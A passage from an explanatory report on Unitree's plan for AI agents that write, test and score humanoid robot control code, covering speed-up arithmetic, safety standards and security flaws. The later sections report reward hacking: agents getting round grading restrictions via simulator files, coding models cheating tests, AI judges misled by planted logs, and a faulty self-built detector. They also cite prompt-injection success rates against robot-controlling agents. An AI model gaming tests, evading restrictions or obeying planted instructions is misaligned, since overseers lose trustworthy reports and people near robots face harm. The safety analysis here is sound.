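Physical Intelligence followed this with two papers in April 2026. *RL Token* uses a VLA's internal representations as a starting point for further reinforcement learning. *π0.7* trains a general model partly on recordings of robots' unaided attempts, to see whether it can match versions each tuned for one task. If one model can replace several specialized ones, a company would have fewer controllers to maintain.

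### Resetting and scoring without a person

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, got rid of most resets by letting each attempt set up the next. Their robot arm practises eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, an AI model looks at the table, identifies which tasks are possible and picks one at random, favouring those the robot does badly. Each task's weight is 1 minus its recent success rate. If the robot closes the drawer 90% of the time but hangs up a mug only 40% of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so when both tasks are possible, the robot is six times as likely to practise hanging up the mug.

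The arm uses a fixed vision-language-action model (VLA) and a small network that learns corrections to the arm's movements. The system applies a correction only if it predicts that the correction will help. In five separate runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed help 30 times, about once every 12 minutes, usually because it had dropped something in an awkward position. People had also recorded 400 demonstrations in advance. The method suits tasks with drawers and mugs, but it wouldn't work for a task that can't be undone, such as cutting a zip tie.

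A fallen humanoid is harder to reset than an object such as a mug. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a humanoid that trains with a robotic teacher, which provides resets, rewards, safety support and a training schedule. This removes much of the human work, but it requires a second robot.

AI models can already judge simple outcomes well, such as whether a drawer is open. Fang and colleagues had a model compare photos taken before and after each attempt. On 100 such pairs, the five models they tried agreed with people between 95% and 100% of the time. But in the real-robot tests of *Harness VLA* (2026), a person still resets the scene and confirms each success.

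A scorer that an agent builds for itself can be much worse. In some of the simulated SEAR tests, the agents had no outside judge. One agent calibrated a success detector on 16 attempts, only three of them failures. Nothing had moved in any of those three, so the calibration data included no example of an object landing in the wrong place. The detector declared success on 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent then saved its conclusion as a fact, and every later session started from the same mistake. Two otherwise identical runs without this detector scored three to five times higher.

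### Which steps work, and on which robots?

| Step in Unitree's loop | Walking and balance | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find ideas in papers | Little evidence | Agents do it, but the benefit is unclear |
| Write rewards or control code | Works, mostly in simulation | Works |
| Train in simulation, then run on a real robot | Works on a robot dog | Works for a few tasks |
| Repeat real tests without a person | Works with a second robot's help | Works for short tasks, with occasional rescues |
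| Score the tests | Works with a second robot's help | Works when the result is easy to see |
| Use real scores to write better code | No clear example | Works for short tasks |
| Build on earlier skills | No clear example | Works sometimes |

Nearly every step of the loop has worked in at least one study, but none of the systems in these studies does every step on a humanoid. DrEureka trained policies in simulation and ran them on hardware, but it never fed the hardware results back to GPT-4. The ENPIRE agents learned from hardware results, but they used robot arms, which can't fall over as a humanoid can. HuGo applied its revision step to a real humanoid, but only for tasks that its existing balance controller could support.

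The best evidence for the loop comes from arms handling small objects, which is awkward for Unitree because it is known for robots that run and dance. Unitree could start by copying ENPIRE with a humanoid's upper body at a bench, letting the agents work overnight on a short task with an obvious result. Existing research suggests this would probably succeed, but success wouldn't show that the loop can teach a whole humanoid to do a job.

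The larger gap in the published research is in long tasks. The fridge loop, in which people could not change the robot's skills, failed after 123 rounds. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to make espresso, but people labelled its attempts, corrected its mistakes and reset the machine.

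## How much could the loop speed up robot development?

AI would have to shorten the whole development cycle, not only the programming, to reach the exponential speed-up Wang is aiming for. After the August speech, China Daily made the more modest claim that development cycles could get shorter as AI takes over parts of the programming, simulation, testing and optimization. How much shorter they get depends mostly on the work that AI doesn't take over.

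### Ten times faster coding

A development cycle takes a robot controller from an idea to a tested new version. It includes coding, simulation and physical tests. If the tests fail for lack of data, someone has to record more. Occasionally the hardware has to change too, for example when a gripper turns out to need a touch sensor.

Suppose one cycle takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on reading and coding, 15 on simulation, 25 on physical tests, 15 on data collection and an average of 5 on hardware changes, which most cycles don't need. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will vary by task. If AI makes the reading and coding ten times faster, those 40 hours become 4 and the other 60 stay the same. The cycle then takes 64 hours, so development goes about 1.6 times as fast.

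Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With p = 0.4 and k = 10, this gives 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56. Even instant coding would give only 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67, so making the agent faster still would hardly help. The share of the cycle spent on coding matters much more. Tenfold faster coding gives a speed-up of 2.7 if coding takes 70% of the cycle, but only 1.2 if it takes 20%. Unitree probably has more to gain on walking and dancing, where most of the practice already happens in simulation, than on handling objects, where its engineers need many attempts on real robots.

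A tenfold speed-up would require the whole cycle to fit into 10 hours. Coding would take 4 hours and hardware changes 5, so simulation, physical tests and data collection together would have to shrink from 55 hours to 1.

### More robots, simulated and real

Simulation is the easiest of these steps to speed up, because a company can rent more processors and run more simulated robots at once. Speeding up physical tests and data collection requires more real robots. The table adds these changes one at a time.

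| Hours per cycle | Today | Coding 10× faster | Simulation 10× faster too | Plus ten robots, 2.3× faster | Plus ten robots, 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and coding | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulation | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Physical tests | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Data collection | 15 | 15 | 15 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Hardware changes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 14.5 |
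| Speed-up | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

The last column assumes that ten robots do ten times the work of one. The column before it uses a factor of 2.3, roughly the gain ENPIRE reports on its pin task from going from one station to eight.

Extra robots help most when a company has to repeat the same test. At two minutes per attempt, 100 attempts with one controller take 200 minutes on one robot and 20 minutes on ten. Extra robots help less when each revision depends on the result of the previous one. If an agent needs 12 successive revisions, it has to test the eleventh before the twelfth, however many robots it has. The spare robots can test alternative ideas in the meantime, although most ideas fail.

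Ten robots also need more supervision than one. The arm that Fang and colleagues left to practise with drawers and mugs needed help about every 12 minutes. Ten such arms would need help about every 72 seconds, which would occupy someone full time.

The table leaves out working hours, which favour the loop. A week has 168 hours and an engineer works about 40 of them, so any step that needs no person could run up to 4.2 times as long each week. The robots would need charging or a power cable, though. Unitree's H2-X lasts at most about eight hours on one charge when standing still, according to 央视财经.

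The table also doesn't show how many cycles a new skill takes. Total development time is the number of cycles multiplied by the length of each. If an agent makes each cycle 1.56 times faster but needs twice as many cycles because it picks worse experiments than an engineer would, development slows down. If it picks better experiments and needs half as many cycles, development goes about three times as fast.

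The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. At difficult points in real AI research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In robotics, a bad choice wastes robot time as well as computer time.

### Would the gains compound?

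So far this is a one-off gain. A company that used to complete 10 cycles a year would complete about 16 with the faster coding agent, and about 16 again the year after.

Wang expects the gain to keep growing as general AI models improve, but faster coding shortens only part of the cycle. If the coding agent in the example doubled its speed every year, the cycle would fall from 100 hours to 80, then 70, then 65, but never below the 60 hours spent on other work.

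Better general models could also shorten other steps. Analysts at CITIC Securities, quoted by 财联社, say that OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 have improved at planning, spatial perception and "real-to-sim" modelling (building a simulated copy of a real scene). Better real-to-sim modelling would save time setting up simulations and might make them more accurate.

Unitree is developing its own models and also works with Chinese and foreign model companies. The loop's progress therefore depends partly on when other firms release better models and what they charge for them. Relying on these firms saves Unitree the high cost of training a leading coding model, but it also means Unitree can't speed up the loop's most important component by itself.

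That would change if the loop became recursive, meaning its output improved the model that drives it. The survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement"; 王零壹, 2026) requires a lasting change to the system itself, but it counts saved programs and organised memories as such changes. A Unitree agent that builds up good notes and tools would therefore partly qualify.

Unitree could also train its own coding model on the code, logs and scores the loop produces. It could then test for recursion by giving the old and new models the same starting controller and the same number of robot hours, and comparing how much each improves the controller.

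A recursive loop can still run out of steam. Suppose the first round improves the coding agent by 10 points on some test, and each later gain is r times the one before. The total gain is

10 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. If r = 1, the agent improves by the same 10 points every round. The improvement is exponential only if r stays above 1, which means each round improves the agent enough to make the next gain larger.

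Researchers have not yet shown this even for software. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (赵志民, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that worked on itself unsupervised for eight days and found seven successive improvements. The later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks, but there was no evidence that they were better at making further improvements. In a more direct experiment, described in 王零壹's November survey, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own internal numbers. It improved for eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar maths problems, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

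### How far AI companies have got

Wang's claim that the top AI companies have, in a sense, already achieved self-evolution goes further than Anthropic's figures. The company estimated in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, up from practically nothing at the start of the year. Claude also collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work, and more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time, according to *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic based the 26% on ratings from its own models, so the exact number is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, Claude did not lead about three quarters of the work. Given how quickly the share rose, Wang's description was premature but not absurd.

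Anthropic is also a real example of the speed-up arithmetic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code that went into its main software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. Amdahl's law makes this unsurprising. If AI had made coding almost instant and research still went less than twice as fast, coding must have been less than half of the work to begin with.

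Checking takes up some of the remaining time. 王零壹 reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction. The same survey cites *RSI Tax*, a study in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. These systems run on computers, so testing them requires neither a robot nor a person to reset the task, for example by refilling a cup.

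The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. A robot maker with the same AI would still have to wait for its robots.

### Is physical testing a lasting limit?

Simulation has already replaced most real practice for walking, and better simulators could do the same for other tasks. If an agent could build an accurate copy of a customer's kitchen overnight, the controller could practise there before the robot arrived.

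World models might also replace some physical tests. CGTN's *China-developed self-evolving AI enables robots to think like humans* (2025) describes one called WoW, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and two universities. It combines a physical simulation model with a vision-language model so that robots can "imagine, verify and self-correct". A developer could use a good world model to reject bad controllers before testing them on a robot. If attempts in the world model could replace nine out of ten real ones, the 25 hours of physical tests in the example would fall to 2.5 without any extra machines.

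Unitree also has an unusually large supply of robots for the tests that remain. Most of the G1s it has built presumably belong to customers, but 100 robots kept for testing could finish the 33-hour check of 50 skills in 20 minutes.

The main counterargument concerns physical contact. Wang himself said in Hangzhou that large models can plan and navigate but cannot yet handle what happens after a robot touches something, 第一财经 reported. In August he said that a language model's input and output are digital codes with almost no error, while a robot picks up some error every time it senses or moves. A simulator has to model friction, softness and slippage accurately to predict these errors. Better simulators would reduce the number of real-world tests, but new materials and new robot hands would still require some.

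Wear testing is harder to shorten, because neither a simulator nor a large fleet can easily replace months of use. Suppose a company wants to know whether a robot hand lasts 5,000 working hours. Testing one hand day and night takes about seven months. Running a hundred hands for 50 hours each also adds up to 5,000 hours, but it doesn't show what happens to a gear in its 4,000th hour. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then have to estimate how the results apply to normal use. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes a rival humanoid, said in October that reliability and service life were among the problems that still had to be solved, 财联社 reported.

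Practising in real time also becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer. Lifting a cup and resetting the scene might take two minutes, but tidying a room could take 20. A hundred attempts at tidying the room would occupy one robot for more than 33 hours, and somebody would have to mess up the room again each time. A fleet can split the attempts, but it needs 100 rooms to do them all at once.

If the invented shares are roughly right, AI and a well-run test fleet could plausibly make Unitree's software development several times faster. That would be a very large gain, because the company's robots need new training for each new task. But an exponential speed-up would require the physical steps to keep getting shorter along with the coding, and there is no sign of that for hardware. Wang said in August that Unitree's Superman prototype had taken just over three months to develop, which is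 very quick for a humanoid. At that pace, a team would finish fewer than four prototypes a year, however fast its agents wrote code.

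## What could go wrong when AI writes and grades a robot's control code?

A development loop improves whatever its tests measure, which may differ from what its engineers want. For example, a robot that earns points for forward speed may learn to dive forwards. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training keeps whatever scores well, and a gap in the scoring rule can be easier to find than a way to do the task.

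*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand on one leg and lift the other. The training program made the task harder whenever the average error over ten joints stayed below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The robot kept both feet on the floor. The hip of the leg it should have lifted was 59 degrees off target, but the average error over all the joints and the whole movement was only about 4 degrees. The program raised the difficulty seven times and never held the robot back. A rule against falling didn't help, because the robot didn't fall with both feet down. Bora's remedy is to check the worst joint instead of the average, and to require that the lifted foot carry almost no weight.

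AI-written rewards have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with similar systems. Of 67 controllers trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned over 75% of the benchmark's reference score. Two human raters judged all nine unnatural, and simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

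Coding agents also exploit the tests they have to pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Training a model's character beforehand didn't prevent it from learning to cheat. In SEAR, Wang and colleagues kept the grading code away from their robot-programming agents, but some still got around the restriction, for example by reading objects' exact shapes from the simulator's files, which a real robot wouldn't have.

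*When the World Is the Test Suite* measures how much an agent gains from seeing the grading code, using 16 simulated tasks in which that code disagreed with the instructions. An agent that could read the code built a skill library that succeeded in 51.6% of test episodes, against 27.8% for an agent that saw only passes and failures. When the researchers regraded the same episodes to match the instructions, the first agent scored 45.0% and the second 47.2%, so the first agent's lead had come entirely from learning to satisfy the mismatched grading code.

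### When AI models score the tests

AI models score some of the tests in Unitree's loop, and the loop searches for code that scores well, so even a fairly accurate judge is risky. Suppose the coding agent writes 100 versions of a controller and only two work. The AI judge accepts both, but also accepts 5% of the 98 failures, or about five. Around 70% of the accepted versions are failures, even though the judge assessed 95% of the 100 versions correctly.

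In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed how training can make this worse. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, while an AI model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. They then ran the trained controllers on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Source of the training score | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
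|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| AI judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the true result | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| AI judge with edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the training with the AI judge had worked. Robometer's overall accuracy also hid a weakness. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, which is barely better than guessing.

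The explanation is that training favours any outcome that scores above its competitors. In a simplified form of Luo and colleagues' model,

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

where a larger β means that training changes the robot's behaviour less. Suppose the arm starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. If the judge gives the first two outcomes 0.6 each and the rest 0.1, then with β = 0.5 successes rise to 30% and wrong drawers to 25%. (The scores are invented, but the starting shares are close to those in the simulation.) Luo and colleagues' fix was to edit the images so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place before Robometer scored them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing.

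General-purpose models can be poor judges too. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward for robot training, reward hacking was the main cause of failure. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot assembling a nut collected more and more reward from an AI judge without completing the task.

Text can also mislead an AI judge. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an experiment in which AI judges watched clips of a robot losing progress. Adding a log line that reported progress turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line did. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. If Unitree's coding agent writes the robot's logs as well as its controller, the scorer probably shouldn't see those logs.

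### What people and held-out tests catch

People easily spot many of the mistakes that AI judges make. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. When the researchers trained a real arm to pick up and place objects, its success rate rose from 5% to 75% with scores from people, to 50% with scores from a judge specially trained for robotics, and to only 10% with scores from the Gemini model.

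Human scoring is slow, but people don't need to score every version. In the example with 100 versions, someone who watched only the seven the AI accepted could throw out the five failures. They would miss any good version the AI had wrongly rejected, but that wastes time, which is less serious than accepting a bad controller that might hurt somebody.

People also miss things, especially force. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a task was done correlated strongly with benchmark scores for tabletop tasks (0.78) but only weakly for the care robot (0.36). For tasks like the care robot's, the scorer also needs force sensor readings.

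Held-out tests, which the agent never sees during development, expose controllers that work only from familiar starting positions. Wang and colleagues divided each simulated task's starting positions into three sets. The agent practised freely on one and received scores from another, while the judge used the third only once, at the end. A held-out test doesn't expose a bad scoring rule, because it is graded by the same rule, so Bora's robot would have passed one with both feet on the floor.

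A second, stricter scoring method can catch that. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models on scores from a leaky evaluator and uses a strict one only for auditing. If the leaky pass rate rises while the strict one doesn't, the model is learning to exploit the evaluator. Unitree could do the same by withholding some human scores from its coding agent.

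### From a passing simulation to a dangerous robot

A controller can also pass a fair simulation test and still be unsafe on hardware. Suppose a program corrects a joint's angle 50 times a second, and each correction in the simulator moves the joint by 1.5 times the error. The joint overshoots, but each error is half the size of the last. An error of 4 degrees becomes 2, then 1, and the joint settles. If the real motor responds 40% more strongly, each correction moves the joint by 2.1 times the error, so each new error is 1.1 times the size of the last. After half a second, the same 4-degree error has grown to swings of more than 40 degrees each way.

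This kind of failure is common enough that developers have to plan for it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that when DrEureka skipped its check of which simulator settings a controller could handle, 15 of 16 set-ups produced controllers that were jerky or unsafe on the real robot dog. In robotic endoscopy, a controller that had looked sound in checks against recorded data failed all 16 physical attempts, each ending in an emergency stop.

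A simulated safety test can be wrong too. In one of Bora's tests, a gentle push from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push four times as fast knocked over only 50%. All the robots had started together, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride. Simulating more robots would only have made the wrong answer more precise. With random timing, the gentle push knocked over 10% of standing robots and the fast one 62%.

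The consequences depend on the robot's weight, and the forces can be large even at walking speed. If a 65-kilogram humanoid such as the H2-X walks into someone at 2 metres per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 65 × 2² = 130 joules. Stopping it within 5 centimetres takes an average force of 130 / 0.05 = 2,600 newtons. A 35-kilogram robot would take 1,400 newtons. The real force depends on which part of the robot hits and how much that part gives way.

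A robot can also complete its task unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports on a safety benchmark in which simulated tabletop controllers succeeded more than 90% of the time but behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes. A loop that scores only task success would keep those controllers.

### Safeguards outside the learned code

The most useful safeguard is a separate program between the controller and the motors that caps force and speed. If the coding agent can't edit this program, a bug in the code it writes can't make the robot exceed the caps. But a cap high enough for lifting a heavy box may be too high for touching a person, and a rule to slow down near people fails if the camera doesn't detect them.

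An emergency stop is harder to design for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a bench. Cutting the power stops the arm, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. A safer stop would make the robot crouch or sit before cutting the power. Those movements need a working controller, so the stopping routine should be separate from the code under test. For early tests, engineers can hang the robot from an overhead harness inside a cage and keep people out.

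Some laboratories also limit what an agent can run without approval. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system for physics experiments in which a command reaches the equipment only with an authorization tied to its exact contents. The system issues that authorization after a simulation has stayed within each device's limits, or after an operator has approved the script.

Staged release protects against rare faults. Suppose a new controller causes a dangerous movement on average once in 1,000 hours of operation. If ten robots run it for 24 hours, there is about a 21% chance that the fault will appear. With a hundred robots, the chance is about 91%. If the company skipped these stages and updated 5,000 robots that each work eight hours a day, it could expect about 40 such movements on the first day.

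### Safety standards for robots that balance

No finished international standard covers walking robots in factories. When ISO, the international standards body, proposed one, it noted that its standards for driverless trucks exclude walking robots, that those for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and that the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

The planned standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The draft applies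 only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover homes. A later Part 2 will cover how companies build these robots into particular applications.

In June, ISO's revised general standard for personal and commercial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its approval phase. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* calls China the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids, though the site is a trade source and its comparison is broad.

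### Unitree's security record

A robot with a sound controller can still become dangerous if an attacker takes control of it. On 20 September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. A nearby attacker could take over the robot completely, and an infected robot could infect others within range, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

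In February 2026 the US vulnerability database published another flaw, this one in the robots' software updates (NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, 2026). An outsider could alter an update and a Unitree robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale, although nobody had publicly shown how to install such an update without the owner noticing.

In August, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over a G1, one of them starting from Bluetooth range. Unitree handled this report much better. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), it fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he called the cooperation close to ideal. But The Hacker News could not confirm that any version of the robot's own software fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*,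 2026). On 24 October, two days after Wang's Hangzhou speech, OffSeq listed a critical flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10, with no known attacks (*CVE-2026-115995*, 2026).

These flaws matter more if Unitree's loop works, because customers' robots would then receive new control code more often. Anyone who could forge an update could replace the controller and remove its force limits. Laflamme says an attacker could disable collision detection on a G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms. The standard defence is a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce and that every robot checks before installing anything.

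The loop also takes in outside information. A hijacked robot could send false test results, and a web page could contain hidden instructions for the coding agent that searches the web for papers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites tests in which coding agents controlled a robot arm and faced harmful requests from users or instructions planted in material such as emails. With GPT-6-series models, the attacks succeeded in 72% to 94% of cases.

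### Alarm in the press

Under Unitree's plan, engineers would still set the goals and score some of the tests. Some press coverage overstates the plan by suggesting that nobody would supervise the loop. On 24 October, for example, TechRadar wrote that Unitree's humanoids would improve "without any input from human engineers".

Videos of malfunctioning robots can make such claims sound alarming. The newsletter Superhuman AI shared a viral clip of a Unitree robot under the heading "Humanoid robot flips out on technician". The badly tuned joint described above would cause much the same thrashing, which looks like anger. It is reasonable to fear that a robot will hurt someone, even if it has no wish to do so. Unitree's immediate problems are bad scoring rules, untested code and forged updates, rather than machines with aims of their own.

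Unitree has said little about how it would deal with these problems. Wang's outline includes constraints, simulation and human scoring, but the published accounts of his speeches give no force or speed limits. They also don't explain who approves a new controller, whether the agent can change its own tests, or how an update would reach customers' robots. Unitree may have answers to all of this internally, and a project still in preliminary research doesn't need a release policy yet. But before any AI-written code runs on a full-size humanoid, there must be limits that the agent can't edit.

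## What can Unitree's own robot models do?

Unitree's loop will need a model that can see, follow instructions and move to get a robot to do housework. Unitree has released its own models since September 2025 under the name UnifoLM. The name stands for a unified large model for robots, according to Unitree's product brochure *G1* (2025). Two of the 2026 models do household jobs on the G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall and runs for about two hours on a charge. They have done dozens of different jobs on video, but the launch reports do not give their failure rates.

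### OminiA listens, looks and moves

On 20 July 2026 Unitree released a video of UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 (the spelling is Unitree's). Humanoid.guide's *Welcome, UnifoLM OminiA!* describes it as a single system for hearing, vision, reasoning and control. Many robots use a separate program for each of these, and every handover can lose information. For example, if a user says "fetch the blue box carefully" and the planning program passes on only "fetch the blue box", the program that moves the arm doesn't receive the instruction to be careful.

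According to IT之家's *宇树发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型，支持全模态交互理解* (2026), the robot in the video does the following:

- It moves a pillow from the floor to the sofa and names the pillow's colour.
- It counts three medicine boxes and says that they are red, blue and yellow.
- It takes a blue medicine box from the third level and brings it up to the top.
- It puts clothes in a laundry basket and plates in a dishwasher.
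- It adjusts the height of a hospital bed, and stops as soon as the user says "stop".

The bed task is the most interesting of these because the robot has to keep listening while it acts. If it finished each instruction before listening for the next, it would keep raising the bed with the patient in it after being told to stop.

*宇树科技发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型* (王, 2026) reports Unitree's claim that the robot worked by itself throughout and coped with disturbances. Neither 王 nor IT之家 gives the model's architecture, training data or success rate. Humanoid.guide adds that Unitree has not released the code or the weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers. Without the weights, nobody outside the company can run the model. It is unclear whether OminiA is one neural network or several that Unitree presents as one.

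Some of the training data may be public, though. By May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted Unitree's recordings of G1s picking up pillows and medicine, putting clothes in a basket and loading plates into a dishwasher. The dishwasher set has about 427,000 rows. If each row is one video frame, at 30 frames a second, that is roughly four hours of one task. The launch reports don't connect these recordings with OminiA, but the overlap with the tasks in the video suggests that the robot had been trained on those tasks, possibly with the same plates and pillows.

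### Spoken commands and a messy meeting room

Earlier in 2026, Unitree showed a robot turning a spoken sentence into a movement that nobody had trained in advance. In the August speech that 雷峰网 transcribed, Wang said that software recognises the words and uploads them to the cloud, where an AI model generates a motion. The system then checks the motion and sends it to the robot. The whole process takes several seconds. One of Wang's examples was a command to hold both hands out level, walk forward a few steps and return to the starting point.

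Wang did not explain what the check involves. It might run the motion in simulation and reject it if the robot falls over or hits its own leg. Some such check is necessary because the same sentence produces a slightly different movement each time, so a team can't rehearse the exact motion beforehand as it can with a fixed dance.

A delay of several seconds is harmless when the robot is walking a short distance, but not when somebody says "stop". If a bed is rising by 2 centimetres a second and the command takes 3 seconds to arrive, the patient rises another 6 centimetres. IT之家 reports that the OminiA robot stopped immediately, so the stop command probably didn't take the same route through the cloud.

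In the speech demonstration, the robot only moved and did not handle anything. Wang said Unitree had since extended the system so that a spoken command could start useful work, with a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) answering questions about the scene. In his example, the robot reports seeing three boxes of medicine, one red, one blue and one yellow. He didn't name the model, but the same answer appears in the OminiA video.

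Wang also described a robot that tidies the meeting room where Unitree trained it. People can mess up the room however they like, and the robot puts it back in order. It is slow and its movements are not very smooth, which Wang attributed to the model having to compute again for every step. If each computation took 0.3 seconds and the robot waited for the result, a 200-step job would include a minute of standing still. Faster chips or a smaller model would reduce this delay, so it is less worrying than the robot having been trained in only one room.

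Wang chose the meeting room because the job is useful and not especially hard, and because Unitree's own rooms are often untidy. The choice is sensible because the company can test the robot every day and a badly placed chair does no harm.

### How WLA-1.0 decides what to do

Unitree announced its next model, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, on 10 September 2026 and described it in much more detail. The model has 6 billion parameters, or weights. WLA stands for "world-language-action". Unlike an ordinary VLA, WLA-1.0 also predicts what a movement will change.

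智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses packing a phone to illustrate one part of the process, and the same task can illustrate the rest. In a hypothetical version, a G1 stands at a table with a phone and an open box on it, and someone tells it to put the phone in the box.

The robot has to find both objects and work out where there is room. A smaller model inside WLA-1.0, UnifoLM-ER-1, provides this ability. Unitree built it from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters that takes images and text. It then trained the model on more than 5 million further samples of tasks such as pointing at a spot in an image, finding objects in two and three dimensions, predicting paths and answering spatial questions using several pictures.

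The model also has to learn what packing a phone does to the scene. For this, Unitree takes recordings of robots at work and compares earlier frames with later ones using optical flow, a method that estimates how far each point in a picture has moved. If a point at (x, y) moves by (u, v) between two frames, its brightness I should stay about the same:

I(x, y, t) ≈ I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)

The method looks for the values of u and v that make this true across the picture. In a simple version, a pixel would count as changed if it had moved more than 2 pixels, or √(u² + v²) > 2. The table top has hardly moved, so its pixels don't count. That leaves the arm, the phone and the area where they meet. Together, Unitree calls these the "dynamic region".

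This is easier when the robot works at a table than when it walks. When a G1 walks to a bin, its camera moves too, so everything in the picture shifts. Optical flow would mark all of it as changed unless Unitree corrected for the camera's movement. 智东西 does not explain how the company deals with this.

The changed region is still a patch of picture, and a language model works by choosing tokens from a fixed list. Unitree therefore converts the region into tokens with a VQ-VAE, or vector-quantised variational autoencoder. This consists of two neural networks and a learned list of codes. One network turns the region into several short lists of numbers, called vectors. The VQ-VAE replaces each vector with the nearest code, and the other network learns to rebuild the region from the codes alone. For a vector z and codes e₁, e₂ and so on, the token is the number k of the nearest code:

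k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖

For example, let z be (0.9, 0.2) and let the codes be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The distances are about 0.22, 1.20 and 0.50. The first code is nearest, so the token is 1. Real vectors and lists of codes are much longer.

Every changed region becomes the same number of tokens, whatever its size. During training, the model receives the current picture along with the instruction or the planned action, and predicts the tokens for the region that will change. From a picture of the phone still lying on the table, it learns to predict changes around the phone, along the arm's path and inside the box.

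### Why predict only part of the picture?

Other developers require much more of their models. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a "world-action model" as one that starts from a model of how scenes change, often a video generator, and learns to produce actions as well. 机器人大讲堂's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026) points out that such models usually have to generate the whole future picture, frame by frame. Most of that work goes into background irrelevant to the task. When a robot folds a towel, only the towel and the patch of table it uncovers change.

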